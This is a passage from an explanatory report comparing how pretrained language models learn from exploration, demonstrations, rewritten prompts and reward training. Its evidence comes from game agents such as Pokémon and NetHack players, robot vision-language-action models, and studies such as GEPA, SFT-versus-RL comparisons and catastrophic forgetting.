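The language model adds more when the scout is weak. When the scout had done only a tenth of its training and solved 55% of the Sudokus, Qwen reached 98%. A single language model also learned nine of the ten versions together and averaged 0.91, whereas each puzzle needs its own scout. However, Wang and colleagues trained only small language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did as well on Sudoku without further training as their best 3-billion-parameter model.

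### Exploring over written strategies

A language model can also explore by itself if it varies its plans instead of its actions. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple developed this idea in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). In one example, a phone agent has to create a note with the ending ".txt" when the app offers ".md". The ending can be changed only from a menu, but the model kept tapping the file name, and adding randomness to its actions only changed where on the name it tapped.

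In Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), the model writes a short strategy before every action. SGE samples the strategy with more randomness than the action, so that attempts follow different plans but carry each one out carefully. During training, the model sometimes also receives a failed strategy, with an instruction to criticise it and propose another. It can also receive successful strategies as inspiration.

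Szot and colleagues compared SGE with GRPO, a standard method that scores each attempt against a group of others. These are the success rates on tasks the models had not trained on:

| Tasks | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | **29.2%** |
| Using phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | **36.7%** |
| Rearranging a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | **60.8%** |
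| Calling software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | **66.6%** |

The coding results on the training problems are also relevant to the view that reward training mostly makes existing successes more likely. Before training, the model could solve 69% of these problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best rival method stayed below that level, with a 64% success rate on a single attempt. SGE reached 73%, so it must have learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved in those 2,048 attempts. The margin is small, but it would have been very hard to reach 73% through ordinary sampling.

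SGE depends on a prior good enough to suggest useful plans. It barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which stayed close to 0% on the hardest coding problems. The model must also generate extra text before every action, and Szot and colleagues acknowledge that this delay limits SGE's use where an agent must respond quickly.

### Pokémon against the clock

Delay put agents at a disadvantage in the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that ran in the second half of 2025 with more than 100 teams. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tracks. In the speedrunning track, an agent had to play *Pokémon Emerald* from the start to the first gym leader, the game's first major opponent. The game did not pause while the agent chose its next action.

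| Player | Method | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | Practice | about 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, the winner | Language model's scripts, then imitation and reinforcement learning | 0:40:13 |
| Average human player | | 1:22:05 |
| Team anthonys | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Language model with the organisers' harness | about 2:24:00 |

Heatz combined a language model, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The language model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. Small networks learned to imitate the scripts, and reinforcement learning then made the networks faster. The runner-up used only reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching milestones along the route. Without a harness, the language models made essentially no progress, wandering or getting stuck in conversations with game characters.

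Ranking the teams by actions instead of time changes the order. Deepest, a team with a language-model agent, came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. One "action" can include several button presses, so this is not a strict count of moves. The count also leaves out the practice Heatz's networks needed before the race. Still, the language model made fewer decisions and lost because each one took longer than those of Heatz's agent, which averaged one action every 1.5 seconds.

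Language models now complete the opening of a Pokémon game more reliably, but good human players are still well ahead. *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) measures progress in *Pokémon Blue* by the number of frames the game displays. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. Opus 5 took about four times as long as the record, while the best language-model entry in the Emerald race took five times as long as the top speedrunner. The games and rules differ, so this is at most weak evidence of progress.

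In the competition's other track, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. Both players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the results, and each player's team is partly hidden. The top eight entrants in each of two formats qualified for the finals, and none of them was a language-model agent. Thirteen of the 16 places went to teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning agents, one to a separate reinforcement learner, and two to a search program called Foul Play.

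The organisers trained their strongest agents on more than 4 million battle recordings reconstructed from human games and 18 million battles from self-play, in which an agent plays against versions of itself. These agents can compete with top human players but are not superhuman.

Language models could not always finish thinking within the normal limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn, so the organisers also offered a setting with almost unlimited time. They think the gap also exists because language models are unreliable at the exact probability estimates that battles require, and because the weaker ones tend to follow a small mistake with worse ones. *PokéChamp* (2025) had earlier tried to make up for this by putting a language model inside a search program that looks several moves ahead. The program played at an expert level, but the time limit restricted how far ahead it could look.

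### NetHack, card games, chess and poker

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels that ends when the character dies. It is the hardest game in BALROG, a set of games introduced in 2024 to test language models. The research group Epoch AI explains that the NetHack score depends on how deep the agent gets, out of 50 dungeon levels, and how experienced its character becomes, out of 30 levels, so an agent can make progress without coming close to winning. According to BALROG's leaderboard page, models have some success in simpler games but struggle in NetHack, especially when they play from images. This may not apply to the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than those the benchmark started with.

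A more recent test suggests that long games are still hard to learn from. Epoch AI has agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long card game, ten times in a row. The agents can keep notes between games, and they know that only the last two games count, so they can use the first eight to experiment. Yet in these practice games, the type of deck each model chose most often made up between 50% and 100% of its choices. Giving the agents a detailed guide by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. Greediness therefore can't be the whole problem, because the guide already contained much of what the agents could have learned by exploring.

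In chess and Go, programs trained by self-play have been superhuman since the late 2010s, and other specialist programs have beaten top professionals at poker. Karten and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that language models consistently lag such systems. They cite Kaggle's Game Arena, but it opened in August 2025 and so is little guide to how strong GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be. It also set language models against each other, and such matches do not show how close the winner is to a specialist program.

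### Why self-play still wins battles

Self-play works well for training because the opponent improves along with the learner. An agent that plays an equal wins about half its games, which is when a win or a loss is most informative. The agent also learns what a particular opponent will punish, whereas a strategy it has read about may be one that good players already know how to beat.

It needs a huge number of games, however, so each decision has to be fast and inexpensive. If one player makes 30 decisions per battle, 18 million battles require 540 million decisions. A language model that took five seconds over each would need about 86 years, or a month with a thousand copies running in parallel. At one cent per decision, the total would be $5.4 million. A small network in a fast simulator avoids most of this time and expense, and it can also respond quickly in a real match.

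The resulting skill can be fragile. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), an agent trained on human recordings and then by self-play won matches against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships. But when researchers trained new agents to beat their strongest ones, the new agents won almost every game after 3 million training steps. Strong human players also learned to beat the first agent after enough games, because self-play had not prepared it for opponents who studied its habits.

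Reinforcement learning has lost most of its lead in games that wait for the player and have no opponent, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. It has kept more of its lead in fast or competitive games, though the battle results are about a year old. Speed may be the easiest problem for language models to fix, since they can write scripts to act for them, as in Heatz's winning agent. However, PromptPO's failure at controlling joint torques suggests that such scripts won't work for every skill.

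## Robot trials of what internet pretraining adds to demonstrations

A robot folding a towel has to choose positions for its hands several times a second, and few people could write a program to make those choices. Engineers therefore often train the robot to imitate demonstrations, which they record while a person steers it by remote control. Robots are a good test of what pretraining contributes because the web has many pictures and descriptions of towels but very few recordings of the commands that make a robot fold one.

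A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, which has trained on web images and text and can answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it by imitation to output robot motions. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named this kind of model and showed how simple the conversion can be. Their model, also called RT-2, receives a camera image and a question such as what the robot should do to pick up an apple. It answers with eight numbers. One controls whether the robot stops, six control how far its hand moves and turns, and one controls the gripper. Each movement has 256 possible sizes, so the model can write it as an ordinary token.

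Such a robot might show semantic generalisation, which means using familiar movements with new words, objects or rooms. It might also show motor generalisation, which means making movements that the demonstrations did not contain.

### New objects, old movements

RT-2 learned from demonstrations that Google had collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Across about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues compared it with several models trained on the same demonstrations, including RT-1, a much smaller model without vision-language pretraining. On familiar instructions, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, success rates fell to 32% for RT-1 and 62% for both versions of RT-2.

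RT-2 could have done better simply because it was larger, so the researchers also varied its size and training. These are the success rates in unfamiliar conditions:

| Model | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 35 million parameters | Demonstrations, without vision-language pretraining | 32% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | From random weights | 9% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Web pretraining, then demonstrations | 42% |
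| RT-2, 5 billion | Web pretraining, then demonstrations mixed with web data | 44% |
| RT-2, 55 billion | Web pretraining, then demonstrations | 52% |
| RT-2, 55 billion | Web pretraining, then demonstrations mixed with web data | 62% |

Pretraining raised the 5-billion-parameter model's score from 9% to 42%, but that gain overstates the benefit, since the smaller RT-1 scored 32% without it. A network with billions of weights probably needs more data than 13 robots can supply, so few engineers would train one from scratch. The gap between 32% and 62% is a fairer estimate, although it also includes the effects of size and design.

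Web knowledge helped even more when an instruction used ideas that were missing from the robot data. For example, the robot had to move a banana near the sum of two plus one, or a drink can to the person with glasses. The two versions of RT-2 succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1.

All of these tasks used movements from the demonstrations. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding and gripping objects by the handle. In another set-up, where the robot had only practised pushing blocks, it moved to the correct pen but let the pen roll off the table. Brohan and colleagues concluded that web data let the robot use its skills in new situations but gave it no new motions.

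### Unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robotics company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, much more data from other robots, and web data such as picture captions. The researchers also trained versions that each left out one source, and tested each version ten times on each of four chores, including putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The robot earned points for each part of a chore it completed.

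Leaving out either of the two sets of recordings from other robots made the scores significantly worse. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference overall, though 40 trials per version could easily be too few to detect a small effect. The web data did help the robot pick out kinds of objects that were absent from the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles, and it helped the model break a chore into steps. Both are semantic skills, so the results fit those of RT-2.

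However, every version started from the weights of PaliGemma, a vision-language model already trained on web data. The experiment therefore shows the value of more web data during robot training, but gives little evidence of how a robot with no web pretraining would perform.

Performance on the chores in new rooms generally improved as the researchers increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. A model trained only on the mobile robots' recordings from the same 104 locations did much worse, so a variety of rooms was not enough without the other data.

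### Pretraining on other robot tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks might teach a robot movements if web data doesn't. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) with a large behaviour model, a policy that learns many tasks from demonstrations. The researchers pretrained it on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then trained it further on one task and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone.

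The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, normally 50 for each policy on each task. The people running the trials did not know which policy was in control, tested the policies in random order, and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places each time. Few robot studies have this many controls, and they matter because a slightly easier starting position can change the result.

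In one new task, setting a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The single-task policy never completed it. Across five complex tasks in simulation, the pretrained model matched the single-task policy with less than 30% of the data. On 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, it was clearly better than the single-task policy on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the researchers changed the scene.

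This is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations a new task needs, even when the task involves difficult movements, such as slicing an apple or installing a bicycle's brake rotor. But the pretraining data came from robots, so the saving can't be attributed to web data. Robot data is also much harder to collect than web data. In the earlier formula for data per task, $P$ is now 1,700 hours of demonstrations, and a person had to guide a robot or a hand-held device through most of them.

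### Whether a better web model makes a better robot policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested web pretraining more directly. They turned nine vision-language models into robot policies by adding to each the same small output network, which made up less than 1% of the weights. They then trained all the weights on the same demonstrations and tested the policies in three simulators.

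Three of the models were also trained starting from random weights. In Calvin, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the pretrained versions completed 3.5 to 4.1 tasks on average, and the versions without pretraining completed 1.1 to 1.8. In Simpler, which has four tasks such as stacking cubes, the pretrained versions succeeded 47% to 55% of the time and the others 15% to 18%. As with RT-2, these large networks may be poor choices for training from scratch, so pretraining could offer a smaller benefit over a network that an engineer would choose for that purpose.

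Models that were better at answering questions about pictures were also better at controlling a robot in Calvin, but not in the other two simulators. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last in Calvin and first in Simpler. The differences in Simpler are partly noise, since each model had only 96 attempts and the top two differed by two successes. Even in Calvin, further training on robot-related questions, such as pointing at a location or judging distances, didn't improve robot control.

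The main weakness was in vision. Freezing the part of the model that processes images cut success in Simpler by about half or more. The training images came from real robots, so unfamiliar simulated graphics can't be the only cause. A model can describe a cup correctly without locating it to the centimetre, but a robot needs its precise position to grasp it.

Kosmos-2 specialises in grounding, or finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to. Grounding may be more useful for robots than general question answering. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes GroundingPI, an experiment that changed only the vision-language model while keeping the robot data and training budget fixed. A grounding model did best in every unfamiliar setting tested.

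A much larger model may still help. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared models from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The researchers froze each model and trained the same kind of action network to turn its internal representations into movements. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% with 50. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings, DeepSeek's success rate averaged 45.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best smaller model.

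That suggests a fivefold saving in demonstrations, but that figure depends on the choice of small model. Another 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 90.4% on the same set of tasks with the full set of demonstrations. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 22.8% in the changed conditions, below the 2-billion version's 29.3%. DeepSeek differs from the others in design and training data as well as size. Freezing may also have handicapped the small models, given how much it hurt the ones Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested.

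The most surprising result came from a real two-armed robot plugging in a charger. The policy built on DeepSeek succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, and the one built on a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 4 of 10. Most of the improvement came in aligning and inserting the plug, which is a motor skill. A gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the policies were equally good, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, web pretraining can add precision to a movement the robot learned from demonstrations, perhaps because it improves the model's visual recognition of the plug and socket.

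### Language models in direct control of robots

Since September 2026, several teams have skipped robot training and let GPT-6 Astra choose the movements. Galbot, a robotics company, tested this in simulation in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra looked at camera images and sent commands to the robot's arms, gripper and base. The team compared it with π0.5, and with a combination in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or replaced them. These are the successes on household tasks, with 25 attempts in each group:

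| Tasks | π0.5 | Astra | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills that π0.5 had trained on | **13** | 7 | **13** |
| Combinations that π0.5 had trained on | 3 | 4 | **7** |
| Combinations new to π0.5 | 1 | **14** | 9 |
| Total out of 75 | 17 | 25 | **29** |

Astra's lead on the new combinations is large, and demonstrations of these tasks can't explain it because Astra received none. Astra did better on the combinations than on the single skills, so the combinations were probably not harder for a model that could work out the steps. In a different benchmark, mostly of picking up and placing objects, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and π0.5 in 18. Neither had training data for those tasks. However, Physical Intelligence published a successor to π0.5 in April, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

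Astra did much worse when the robot had fingers instead of a gripper. On ten tasks such as hanging up a mug, it scored 16.6 out of 100, while π0.5 scored 44.2 after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. Together they scored 61.6. Astra changed only 12% of π0.5's movements, mostly to correct missed grasps and bad placements.

Astra can also learn from demonstrations without any change to its weights. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*) gave it demonstrations, in its context, of the same task in a different scene. They tested it on five difficult simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. Its success rate was 64% without demonstrations and 86% when it received video frames, a written description of the steps and the recorded movements. With only the first and last frames, its success rate fell below the baseline, to 46%.

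Astra sometimes learned a different way to move by seeing the recorded movements. In one task, it had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It kept trying to grasp the mug from above, but the open door got in the way. After seeing the recorded movements, it changed the angle of its arm and completed the task. This is a small example of learning a motor strategy from very little data, because Astra had to adapt the demonstration to a new scene.

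Astra succeeded in only 40% of attempts on real robots when given no demonstrations. It was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed some tasks completely, and some of its grasps were unsafe. On simulated tasks that were easy to understand but required precise turning and alignment, it succeeded 11.1% of the time. In a pilot study on a two-armed robot, *VICTR* (2026) similarly found that Astra always identified the right objects but was limited by how well it carried out the movements.

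### What practice with rewards adds

A robot that learns only by imitation has no direct way to find out which of its own mistakes matter, and those mistakes can compound. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to deal with this. Its method, RECAP, works roughly as follows:

1. The model trains on demonstrations of many tasks.
2. The robot attempts a task, and people can step in to correct it.
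3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out from each point.
4. The software labels each action by whether it led to a better result than the value function predicted.
5. The model trains on all the actions along with their labels. When the robot works on its own, the software asks for actions with the good label.

The model can therefore learn from bad actions as well as good ones, and it keeps the skills it learned by imitation. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, reports that RECAP raised the success rate at folding laundry from 60% to over 90%. But the review wrongly describes RECAP as a simpler method that discards failed attempts, so its figures may also be unreliable.

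Without such a start, reinforcement learning on real robots can take a great deal of practice. QT-Opt, an early system, trained on more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the same review. Practice on this scale is much easier in a simulator, which can run many copies of a robot at once and where nothing breaks when one falls, so engineers commonly train walking robots by reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulator can also reward every small improvement in speed or balance, which avoids the combination lock's problem of a single rare reward.

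In Galbot's tests of finger movements, a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the task did much better than Astra. A simulated hand had to keep turning a cylinder to match a moving target. The trained policy was on target 76.9% of the time, and Astra 0.51%. With a rectangular block, both held on in all five attempts, but the trained policy was on target 63.5% of the time and Astra 4.4%. Astra rarely moved its fingers to new positions, so the block turned too slowly. The comparison somewhat favoured the trained policy, which could act more often and had started from four of the five block positions in training.

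Walking was harder still, and Astra failed all five attempts to get a simulated humanoid robot across an obstacle course. It had to write 1,625 numbers for each half-second of movement, which a trained controller then tried to follow. Astra was given notes on its earlier failures and, for the last attempt, a recording of walking. That attempt ended 6.5 metres short of the goal after 30 seconds of simulated time, while PASSAGE, a system with a learned motion generator, reached the goal in 13 seconds using the same controller. Astra's last attempt took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computation, with the simulation paused during each call.

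The format was a large part of the problem, because few planners of any kind could write consistent joint positions as text. Astra did better when it could give simpler commands, such as a speed or a position for a hand, to controllers that could already move the whole body. With these controllers, it beat the published results of standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, including DreamerV3 and SAC, on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

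## Teaching the same pretrained model by text, by demonstration and by reward

Most of the comparisons so far are between a pretrained agent and one with a much weaker prior, so they mix the effect of the prior with the effect of the learning method. Researchers can separate the two by teaching copies of one pretrained model in different ways. The copies all start with the same prior, so any difference in how much practice they need, or in how well they handle a changed task, comes from the teaching.

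A developer can teach a pretrained model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights, by training the weights on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or by training them on rewards.

### Learning by rewriting the instructions

Reward training usually reduces each attempt to a score, although the attempt also leaves a written record of reasoning, searches and error messages. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that learns from this record. It works like this:

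1. The software starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation problems.
2. It picks a prompt from its collection and runs the model with that prompt on three training problems.
3. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The software tries the new prompt on the same three problems. If the score improves, the prompt joins the collection, and the software scores it on all the validation problems.
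5. When the budget of rollouts runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In the second step, the software picks only from prompts that do best on at least one validation problem. A prompt that solves one hard problem can therefore stay in use even if its average score is mediocre. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt so far. Greedy selection hurt performance here, as it did in the button-pressing tests.

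One of the systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its original prompt contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version contained instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

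Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the same model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO makes a group of attempts at one problem and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, each success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task:

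| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | **62.3** | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | **52.3** | 7,051 |
| PUPA, getting outside help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | **91.9** | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | **38.6** | 3,593 |
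| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | **52.0** | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | **38.0** | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | **54.9** | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with about a sixth as many rollouts on average. It used most of its rollouts to score prompts and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best ones. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GRPO ended slightly below the untrained model on that task, so the figure does not mean that GEPA learned the same thing 35 times faster.

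GEPA's lead is about eight test questions on IFBench and one on LiveBench-Math. Its large wins were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the written feedback listed the documents the system still had to find. GRPO received only a score. GEPA's advantage therefore comes partly from richer feedback. This is a real benefit of learning through language, but it requires an evaluator that can report what went wrong.

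GRPO may also have been capable of larger gains. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and its 24,000 rollouts were modest compared with other projects, which use up to hundreds of thousands. According to the settings, the software accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those are training steps, the 500-step run changed the weights only 25 times. For most tests, the team trained a small set of added weights, but the gap was similar when they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

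Another advantage of written instructions is that a different model can use them. The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

### Where better instructions stop helping

GEPA does not help with every task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried it on two newer models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On 250 mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. On HotpotQA, it improved neither model's test score. With Qwen, it kept the original one-line prompt, and with DeepSeek, a small improvement on the validation problems did not carry over to the test.

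This doesn't contradict the earlier success on HotpotQA, because the task was different. The system in the original study had to search for the paragraphs it needed, while Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, so better search instructions could not help. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek's improvement came mainly from giving complete answers in the format the scoring program expected. The study did not include reward training, so it doesn't show whether a stronger version of GRPO would have beaten GEPA.

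Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), whose team includes GEPA's lead author, write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that changing the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains from training the weights. They alternated the two, using GEPA to improve a set of prompts, then training the model on rewards for six steps with those prompts, and repeating the cycle.

On two tasks, predicting the output of programs and a hard version of HoVer, this combination reached the best score of reward training alone in a third of the training steps. In mathematics it needed about 70% as many steps. These figures exclude the additional rollouts that GEPA's search uses between training steps.

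On the hard version of HoVer, the new prompts alone gave 10.6%, the new weights alone gave 11.6%, and both together gave 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the weak instruction-following of the model they used for mathematics. Skill at algebra may also be harder to put into instructions than a search strategy, which would fit GRPO's better result on AIME too.

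Text can also produce the first successes that reward training needs. In a puzzle about finding a path between two points in a network, the base model almost never succeeded, and reward training alone made no progress for about 250 steps. GEPA received feedback on where each path had gone wrong, which made even failed attempts informative. The model began to earn rewards after about 50 steps when it used GEPA's prompts.

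### Whether demonstrations teach rules or only answers

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rules. These are the scores under the changed rules, with navigation measured by the share of correct steps:

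| Task | Before | After demonstrations | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | **15.0%** |
| Card game in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | **14.2%** |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | **91.8%** |
| Navigation in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | **45.0%** |

Rewards brought only small gains in the card game, but demonstrations clearly did damage. A score of 1.3% is far below what an agent would get by choosing at random from a handful of directions. The model probably kept answering with compass directions, which would mean that it had learned one form of answer too rigidly, not that it had lost the ability to navigate. Berseth's fine-tuned Qwen model, which hardly improved at generalisation, had a milder version of this problem.

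However, reward training achieved this with a model that had already trained on demonstrations. Chu and colleagues found this first stage necessary to make the model's output orderly enough for rewards to work. During reward training, a checking program also gave the model written feedback and let it revise its answers.

The demonstrations may have been poorly suited to teaching rules. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that they lacked long written reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which demonstrations with reasoning and varied prompts led to better generalisation than rewards did.

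The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks, in subjects such as science and planning. GRPO raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training on one correct solution per problem did less well, but GRPO used eight attempts at each problem, which gave it about eight times as much data.

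When the researchers trained on as many correct solutions as GRPO had found, about 39,000, the model came close to GRPO's result. They then added 98,000 incorrect solutions to match GRPO's total number of attempts, and the model did about as well as GRPO. The incorrect solutions helped, probably because many of them contained correct steps. The larger sets also covered more of the rare solution methods, which the model then used more often on the other tasks.

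Training on the best set of demonstrations beat GRPO, but 90% of that set came from a model already trained with GRPO, and the other 10% from a larger model. The demonstrations therefore depended on GRPO's rollouts, just as the BabyAI demonstrations depended on a reinforcement learner. Hou and colleagues show that imitation can generalise as well as reward training if the data is good enough, but they don't show that it needs less practice overall.

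Answer format may have distorted this comparison as well. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the GRPO model scored 45.7%, while a model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the second model must often have failed to answer in the expected form. Some of the apparent failures to generalise in these studies may be formatting errors.

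### Why reward training forgets less

A model can lose old skills as it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Models trained with rewards performed nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while models trained on demonstrations got worse at them as the new skill improved, most sharply when that skill was mathematics.

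Their explanation is that a model forgets more the further its behaviour on the new task moves from where it started. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is the new one, then

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. Keeping only the correct answers in their existing proportions gives A 75% and B 25%, a distance of 0.32 bits from the original model. A demonstrator who always answers B is also right every time, but copying that demonstrator moves the model a distance of 2.32 bits.

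Reward training tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it is on-policy: the model trains on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens what it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the model's correct answers gives a distribution that is always right and is as close as possible to the original. Demonstrations can come from any source, so they can pull the model towards a distant solution even when a closer one would work.

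In a small network that learned to tell odd from even digits, this distance accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ raised that to 96%, but the exchanged version accounted for only 71% in the language models. Forgetting also stayed low when a model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, but it was high when a model learned from other models' right and wrong answers. This is good evidence that forgetting stays low because the model practices on its own attempts, not because it is penalized for mistakes.

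Demonstrations can also reduce forgetting if they stay close to what the model already does. In the digit task, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original behaviour, and training on these caused even less forgetting than training with rewards. As in Hou and colleagues' experiments, the choice of training data mattered more than whether training used imitation or reward.

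A model that keeps its old skills may still be unable to learn new ones. Tiwari and colleagues used rewards to train a model on mathematics and then on the hard version of HoVer. Its success rate on HoVer dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model whose mathematics training had alternated between prompts and rewards learned HoVer about as well as one with no earlier training. The difference was much smaller when the first subject was physics, with final scores of 19.9% and 24.2%. All these tests measure skills, so a model could pass them even if reward training had changed its values.

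### Learning from consequences and from a teacher

According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, training on demonstrations before training with rewards helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. Some newer methods aim to make better use of demonstrations or to replace them.

A demonstration shows what the expert did, but not what would have happened otherwise. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* therefore has the model try its own alternatives at each step of a demonstration and observe the results. The model can then learn from them without a reward in either of two ways. It can learn to predict the results before it trains on the expert's actions, or it can write an explanation of why the expert's action was better and train on that explanation. In WebShop, for example, it might explain that the red shirt costs $30 when the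 customer's limit is $20.

Both versions beat plain imitation in all eight environments tested, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On WebShop, the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the largest model's rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. The method outperformed imitation on the full set of demonstrations while using only an eighth of them on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. But it needed more practice in the environment, with up to ten times as many recorded steps as the demonstrations contained. That trade is worthwhile when experts are expensive and mistakes do little harm. The method also gave GRPO a better starting point than plain imitation did.

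*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) later found almost no benefit from early experience on ALFWorld, where plain imitation scored 82.5% and the two versions of early experience scored 83.1% and 83.3%. Its imitation learner scored 77.6% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 64.1% for the original one, which used the same base model. Some of the original improvement may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

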